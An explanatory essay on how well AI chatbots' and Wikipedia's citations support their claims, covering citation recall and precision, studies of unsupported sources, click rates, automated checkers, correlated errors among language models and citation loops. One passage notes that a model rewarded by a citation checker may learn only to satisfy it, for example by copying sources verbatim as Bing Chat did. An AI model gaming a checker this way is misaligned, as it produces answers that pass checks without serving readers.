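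Finally, the source may say what the answer says but be a bad source. Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. Perplexity used a satirical column about Tesla owners in an otherwise factual answer without mentioning that it was satire. Opening the link helps only if the reader notices that the article is old or satirical. Wikipedia's editors try to deal with this by rating sources. Without such ratings, an encyclopedia can end up citing sites like Stormfront, as Grokipedia has.

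Bad citations also harm the sources they name, because readers can blame a publisher for a claim it never made. In separate BBC research, 42% of adults said they would trust an original news source less if an AI summary of it contained errors.

### Recall and precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures of how well an answer's citations do their job:

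citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations ÷ all statements

citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

They treated each sentence as one statement. Suppose a chatbot gives this five-sentence answer, with links to pages A to E:

| Sentence | Cited pages | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Iceland became a republic on 17 June 1944. | A gives the date; B is about Icelandic horses | Yes |
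| Voters had approved the change in a referendum in May. | A reports the referendum | Yes |
| At Thingvellir, parliament chose Sveinn Björnsson as the first president. | C reports the choice; D gives the place | Yes |
| Germany was occupying Denmark at the time. | None | No |
| The Danish king refused to accept the result. | E reports that he sent his congratulations | No |

Three of the five sentences have full support, so recall is 60%. Four of the six citations support their sentences, so precision is 67%. Pages C and D both count because neither covers the whole sentence alone, but together they do. If C had covered the whole sentence, D would not have counted.

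An answer that cited every page on the web after each sentence would have high recall but very low precision. If only one sentence in a five-sentence answer had a citation, and that citation was good, precision would be perfect but recall would be only 20%.

Neither figure measures whether a sentence is true. The sentence about the occupation of Denmark is true, but it lowers recall because it has no citation. A false sentence would raise both figures if the cited page made the same mistake. Liu and colleagues wanted a citation for every statement about the world, even one as obvious as "the Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. Wikipedia's verifiability rule requires citations for far fewer statements, so a good Wikipedia article can have rather low recall.

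### How often the sources support the answer

In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues asked Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat 1,450 questions each. All four services searched the web and cited what they found. The questions ranged from old Google searches to essay topics from an Oxford entrance exam. The 34 people who judged the answers had first passed a test on the judging guidelines.

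On average, 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence beside them (precision). YouChat's recall of 11.1% lowered the average considerably; the other three services averaged 65%. Recall was also lower on the essay topics (44.3%), probably because no web page directly answered them and the services wrote unsupported sentences instead.

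The judges nevertheless rated the answers 4.5 out of 5 for helpfulness. YouChat had the worst recall and precision but the highest helpfulness rating, while Bing Chat had the best precision (89.5%) and the lowest helpfulness rating. Across the four services, the correlation between precision and helpfulness was −0.96. With so few services, that could easily be a coincidence, but Liu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Bing Chat often copied its sources closely, which made its sentences easy to support but not always relevant. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution.

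These services look less bad when compared with Wikipedia. In the WikiCrow experiment, the cited source supported 61.5% of the statements from Wikipedia's gene articles, roughly the same as for Bing Chat. The two studies divided up the text differently, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that requiring citations to support 100% of statements would be an unusually high standard.

Kevin Wu and colleagues (2025) built SourceCheckup, a program that splits an AI model's medical answer into statements and checks each one against its cited sources. They used it on seven models' answers to 800 medical questions. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement. If unsupported statements occurred at random, about 83% of answers with five statements would contain at least one (1 − 0.7⁵), so they were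 apparently concentrated in some answers. A reader who finds one bad citation in an answer therefore has good reason to check the others.

The EBU/BBC study is larger in some ways but measures something broader. Broadcasters working in 14 languages collected 2,709 answers in May and June 2025 and rated them. They found a significant problem of some kind in 45% of the answers and a significant problem with sources in 31%. The 31% includes answers with no sources, so it isn't directly comparable to recall or precision. Gemini had significant problems with sources in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% for both Copilot and Perplexity.

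The study's design may have made Gemini look worse than it was in ordinary use. Each question began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Gemini often responded with phrases like "according to CBC News" without linking to CBC, and the study suggests the request may have prompted this. The judges also worked for organisations that want more control over how AI companies use their work, which may have made them strict.

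The assistants were improving, with the share of BBC-rated answers that had a significant problem falling from 51% to 37% in about six months. The EBU was still quoting the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Those figures are a poor guide to current assistants because the study tested ChatGPT with GPT-4o and Gemini with 2.5 Flash, which are now old.

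### How many readers look

*Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (Piccardi, Redi and colleagues, 2020) measured how readers of the English Wikipedia used footnotes during two four-week periods in 2018 and 2019. Readers clicked on a reference in 0.29% of page views. The rate was 0.56% on computers and 0.13% on phones. Over a month, nobody clicked on 93% of the 24 million web addresses that the articles cited.

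Some of those clicks weren't checks. People clicked on citations more often in short, poor articles, which suggests that many were looking for information the article lacked. But readers with a mouse could also see a source's title without clicking, by hovering over the footnote, and this was by far the most common thing they did with citations. Hovering allows a weak check, such as seeing that a date comes from a university press book.

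These figures suggest that the earlier guess of one reader in 1,000 was too high. Suppose an article has 50 linked sources and readers open each of them equally often. At the average rate, any one source gets a click about once in 17,000 page views. But 83% of the articles that people visited had fewer than about 300 views in four weeks, so for most articles ordinary readers can't be much of a deterrent. Editors may be more of one, but Piccardi and colleagues excluded anyone who had edited during the period. Although the rate is low, the total is still large, at more than 14 million clicks in a month according to *Navigating Knowledge* (2025).

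People rarely click the links in AI answers either. Pew Research Center (2025) analysed the March 2025 web browsing of 900 American adults. Google showed an AI summary for 12,593 of their 68,879 searches, according to TechSpot's *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*. Users clicked a link in the summary in 1% of visits to pages with an AI summary, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic*. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary.

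People report checking far more often than this. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 4% of respondents across 27 countries and territories said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% from a search engine. Most of that difference arises because only 9% of respondents use chatbots for news. Among those who do, 42% say they always or often click through, according to Press Gazette. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, gives a figure of one in four for ChatGPT users.

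Part of the gap between 42% and 1% arises because the first is a share of people who read news on a chatbot, while the second is a share of visits by all Google users. But the Reuters Institute also warns that people may misremember what they do or give the answer that sounds responsible. More encouragingly, it found that chatbot users were more likely than search users to say they clicked to verify the news or learn about the source.

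At face value, the 1% click rate for citations in AI answers is higher than Wikipedia's 0.29%. But those clicks do less good, because a reader who finds a bad citation in an AI answer can't correct it for later readers, as a Wikipedia reader can.

### Letting a program check

Simple software can open every link, which no reader will do, and detect when a page doesn't exist. If the page exists, developers can give it to a language model along with the sentence that cites it and ask whether the page supports the sentence.

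SIDE, a system that researchers described in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in October 2023, looked for Wikipedia citations that were unlikely to support their claims and searched the web for better ones. It had learned from the references in Wikipedia's best articles. The University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24* (2025) reports that, among the 10% of citations that SIDE rated most doubtful, people preferred its suggestion to the existing source 70% of the time. But Aleksandra Urman, a computational scientist at the University of Zurich, pointed out that Wikipedia users who tested the system were twice as likely to prefer neither source as to prefer SIDE's. At most a third of them can have chosen its suggestion, which suggests that SIDE was better at finding weak citations than at replacing them.

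Even people sometimes disagree about whether a source supports a claim. Liu and colleagues' judges agreed with one another a little over 82% of the time on some questions. In tests of SourceCheckup, the program's verdicts matched the consensus of a panel of doctors 88% of the time. A checker about that accurate could still be very useful for chatbots. Suppose 250 of 1,000 citations don't support their sentences, and a checker flags 90% of the bad citations and 10% of the good ones. If the developer removes everything it flags, 700 citations remain and only 25 of them are bad. The share of bad citations falls from 25% to under 4%, though 75 good ones are also removed.

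The same checker would be less helpful where bad citations are rare. If only 20 of the 1,000 were bad, it would flag 18 of them along with 98 good ones, and volunteers would spend most of their time on false alarms. They would do better to start with the citations the program rates most doubtful, as SIDE did.

Some tools check a claim only when the reader asks. Citation Needed, an experimental browser extension from the Wikimedia Foundation, lets people select a sentence on any web page, then finds a relevant Wikipedia article and uses ChatGPT to check whether the article supports the sentence. This makes checking quicker, but readers who never open footnotes probably won't select sentences either. To protect those readers, an AI system's developer has to run the check before the answer appears.

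Developers can also use the results to train a model by rewarding it for citations that pass. Liu and colleagues mention two projects, from 2021 and 2022, that used human preferences to train models to support their answers with evidence. Such a reward could partly replace the historian's fear of being caught. The usual weakness is that the model may learn only to satisfy the checker. Copying a source word for word, as Bing Chat often did, is an easy way to pass, even if the copied sentence doesn't answer the question.

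A checker that compares a sentence only with its source will also pass the claim about the Oxford vaccine trial, because the BBC article from 2006 supports it. Developers could add a check on dates, or a list of unreliable sites like the one Wikipedia's editors keep, but somebody has to decide which sites belong on the list. A checker also can't check a claim against a printed book or an article behind a paywall unless its developer has obtained the text.

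## When agreement between sources is evidence

A reader who can't get a cited book can still consult another source. If a second historian, working from different papers, also dates the treaty to 1894, the date becomes much more likely. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet calculated how strongly such agreement counts as evidence when a group settles a yes-or-no question by majority vote.

Suppose three sources each answer such questions correctly 80% of the time, and a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by another any likelier. All three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³). Exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. With five sources the figure is 94%, and with nine it is 98%. The general formula for an odd number of sources, n, each with a chance p of being right, is:

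chance of a correct majority = sum of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ for every k above n/2

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which k sources are right. As n grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 if p is above one half, but falls if p is below one half. For example, three sources that are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35% of the time.

Agreement is stronger evidence when there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose two historians each give the right year 80% of the time and otherwise pick one of ten wrong years at random. They will agree on the right year 64% of the time and on the same wrong year only 0.4% of the time, so a year they agree on is more than 99% likely to be right. On a yes-or-no question, two equally good sources would agree on the wrong answer 4% of the time, so an answer they agree on would be only 94% likely to be right.

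### Many reports from one witness

In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the United Nations that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons, and cited four sources. American military intelligence had circulated almost 100 reports on the subject. A presidential commission found two years later that virtually all of the information came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The number of reports was badly misleading, because repeating one man's claims added little evidence that they were true.

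Alvin Goldman makes the same point with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The likelihood ratio for two sources, X and Y, who both assert a claim is:

ratio for both = ratio for X × (chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is true ÷ chance that Y agrees with X if it is false)

A blind follower always agrees with the guru, so the second part is 1 ÷ 1 and the follower's agreement adds no evidence, even though the follower is exactly as accurate as the guru. The same is true of a follower who agrees 80% of the time, whether the guru is right or wrong, because 0.8 ÷ 0.8 is also 1.

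When a second source agrees with the first, its agreement adds evidence only if it is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. That can be true if the second source reached the belief separately, as another eyewitness would, or if it looked for flaws in the first source's reasons and found none. A Wikipedia editor who checks a date against the cited book adds some evidence, but one who copies the sentence into another article adds none.

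The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people should presume experts are independent unless there is evidence otherwise. Goldman replied that people in one field are very often influenced by the same third person, even if they never influence each other. His reply seems right, and it applies even more strongly to language models, because their developers train them on much of the same text.

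### The effective number of sources

Most sources fall somewhere between fully independent and copies of one another. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, r, which is 0 if one source is no more likely to be wrong when the other is, and 1 if the two are always wrong together. Suppose two sources are each wrong 20% of the time. Both will be wrong 4% of the time if they are independent, but 12% of the time if r is 0.5.

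*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that correlation increases the variance of a group's vote count by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. Dividing by that factor gives the number of independent sources that the group is worth:

effective number of sources = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Ten sources with an average correlation of 0.5 are worth 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8 independent ones. A hundred are worth 1.98. Adding more sources at the same average correlation never brings the total above 2, which is 1 divided by that correlation.

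*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a related limit on the accuracy of majority votes. In its model, each source has a hidden score and makes a mistake when the score is too low. Some of the variation in these scores comes from a cause that all the sources share. If each source is right 80% of the time and the shared cause accounts for half of the variation, the formula implies that the majority would be wrong about 12% of the time, even with an unlimited number of sources. A majority of three independent sources with the same individual accuracy would be wrong slightly less often, about 10% of the time.

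### Language models that make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer. They used existing answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, they looked only at questions that both got wrong, because two accurate models will agree on most questions however independent they are.

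On the first leaderboard, each question had three wrong options, so two models guessing among them would agree a third of the time. The models actually agreed 60% of the time on average. On the second, where most questions had ten options, chance agreement was about 13%, but the models agreed 42% of the time on average. Models from the same company agreed more often, but shared ownership explained only a small part of the agreement. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong option 99.9% of the time.

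Some of this agreement has causes other than shared training. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even independent sources would share some errors. Mistakes in the answer key would also inflate the figures, since two models that both answered correctly would be counted as sharing an error. Such mistakes could partly explain why Kim and colleagues found more agreement on errors among more accurate models. But if the finding holds up, better models will make fewer mistakes, and asking another model will be less likely to catch those that remain.

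*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven companies. The models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer for each pair was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than the best single model, at 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

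All nine models agreed on 319 of the pairs, and on those they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Rewording the question made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step or keeping only the best model from each company made the errors slightly more alike.

Panels of people seemed to provide roughly twice as much independent evidence as the models. This comparison is unfair to the models because the majority of people defined the right answer, so a mistake that most people made could not count as one. But on a different task with a fixed answer key, the nine models still provided only about as much evidence as two independent models would.

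*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even stronger pattern in October. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote can't recover a right answer that only a few models give. A vote may still help someone who doesn't know which model is best, since it can beat the typical model.

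Shared errors also make it risky to use one model to check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated weaker models, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

The correlation between models' errors depends partly on the information they are given. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one model to identify members of the public in recordings of council meetings, but supplied the information in three different ways. The three versions made somewhat different mistakes, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any single version. Varying the information given to a model may therefore help more than using models from different companies.

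### Asking the same model again

A chatbot picks among likely continuations with some randomness, so a reader can ask it the same question several times and compare the answers. Each attempt needs a new conversation, because a model with its earlier answer in view may simply repeat it. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, which showed that it was guessing. No single answer would have revealed this.

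The opposite inference, from consistent answers to correct ones, is much weaker. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) found that models don't always spread their guesses evenly when they don't know an answer. If a model learned the wrong year from a widely copied web page, it may give that year every time.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly shows its most common answer, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose a model gives the correct year 60% of the time and one particular wrong year otherwise. The majority of 101 attempts will be correct about 98% of the time. If the model gives the correct year only 40% of the time, the majority will be correct about 2% of the time, so asking once would be more reliable. Wittgenstein made fun of a similar mistake, that of someone buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true.

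### How a claim comes back as its own source

In 2008 an American student edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also known as the Brazilian aardvark, a name he had invented. Newspapers repeated the name, and the article later cited one of them as evidence. The editors were following the rule about published sources, but the newspaper had got the name, directly or indirectly, from Wikipedia.

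Language models make such loops much easier to form. Developers train models on encyclopedias, and people use the models to write web pages. Other models then learn from those pages or find them in a search, and somebody may paste their output into a new encyclopedia article, citing one of the pages. A reader who checks a claim in that article can find an encyclopedia, several websites and two chatbots that all agree, although nobody since the first writer has looked at any evidence.

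*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in August 2026, about 24% of the web pages a crawler can reach contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was lowest, at 11.6%, among sites such as Wikimedia's that have the best connections to other well-connected sites. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found significant signs of AI writing on only 10% of English-language pages in July, but on more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release.

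Both studies used the same detection program, Open Pangram, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate methods. Visokay and colleagues also used a second detector on English pages and corrected for both detectors' errors. They did not count the commercial version of Pangram as an independent check, because its errors were too similar to the open version's.

Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, estimated that at least 4.4% of new English articles in August 2024 contained significant machine-written text. They ran two detectors on 2,909 articles. One flagged 156, the other 96, and 45 articles were on both lists. If the lists had been unrelated, about five articles would have been on both. The detectors also flagged 39 and 31 articles from before March 2022, when hardly anyone wrote with language models,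 but those lists had none in common. The detectors' false alarms were apparently independent, so their agreement on the 45 newer articles is good evidence that those articles contain machine-written text.

Other estimates cover different groups of articles. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that teaches students and others to edit Wikipedia, reported in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* that a detector had flagged 178 of the 3,078 new articles from its programmes since 2022, or about 6%. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) reports that the detector flagged just above 10% of the text its students added in the first half of 2026, down from a peak in spring 2025, before the organisation started to intervene. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang et al., 2026) puts the influence of language models at only about 1% in certain categories of article.

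Figures for the Korean Wikipedia are more exact because it labels edits made with its own AI tool, WikiVault, which people mostly use for translation. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (Song, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) found that only 55 editors used the tool in ten months, but it accounted for 11.1% of new articles and 27.0% of added text. The translations also carried over the English editors' choices about what to include and how to present it. A reader who compares the Korean and English articles on a subject may therefore be comparing an article with its translation.

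AI systems also cite machine-written encyclopedias. In March 2026, Law counted 356,200 citations of Grokipedia and 24,914,778 of Wikipedia in a database of AI answers kept by Ahrefs, a search-marketing company (*Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, 2026). Wikipedia had 70 times as many citations but about 1,600 times as many visits from search engines, so Grokipedia was much more prominent in AI answers than its human readership would suggest. Grokipedia may have been near its peak at the time, since *Grokipedia Continues To Drop in Search Visibility And AI Search Visibility* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026) reported in April that it had begun to appear much less often.

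An answer that cites both Wikipedia and Grokipedia may have only one independent source, because many of Grokipedia's articles are adapted from Wikipedia's. Law found that pairs of articles on the same subject were usually very similar in meaning. Grokipedia's agreement with Wikipedia therefore often adds no evidence, and a disagreement may just mean that one of them is out of date. DiResta and Robertson warn that errors in an encyclopedia that has stopped updating can spread into answers that people read elsewhere, and a later correction to the encyclopedia won't necessarily reach those answers.

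### Finding a source that adds something

The best second source is one that would probably be right even if the first were wrong, and it isn't always the most accurate one available. Suppose a chatbot is right about yes-or-no questions 80% of the time, and a reader can check its answer with either a second chatbot that is equally accurate or an old reference book that is right 70% of the time. If the chatbots' errors have a correlation of 0.5, an answer they agree on is right about 86% of the time. If the book's errors are independent of the first chatbot's, an answer they agree on is right about 90% of the time.

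A reader might compare a chatbot's date for a treaty with a newspaper from the week of the signing or a scan of the document. A chatbot that opens the scan is also a better check than one that answers without looking anything up, even if both run on the same model. Old books also have shared sources, and historians can copy one another's mistakes for a century.

Shared mistakes can reveal copying. The 1975 edition of the *New Columbia Encyclopedia* included an entry on Lillian Virginia Mountweazel, a photographer who never existed, reportedly so that the publisher could catch anyone who copied its text. Two encyclopedias can independently include an entry on Mendeleev, but a second encyclopedia with an entry on Mountweazel probably got it by copying. Readers can use the same test when two websites share an unusual misspelling or a wrong middle name.

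Readers can also trace each report back to whoever first observed the fact, and count those observers instead of the reports. This is slow, and it is impossible when a model answers from memory. The reader also still has to judge whether the first observer was reliable. But tracing can show how little evidence there is. Anyone who had traced the reports about Iraq's mobile laboratories would have arrived at one defector in Germany, whom German intelligence would not let the Americans question.
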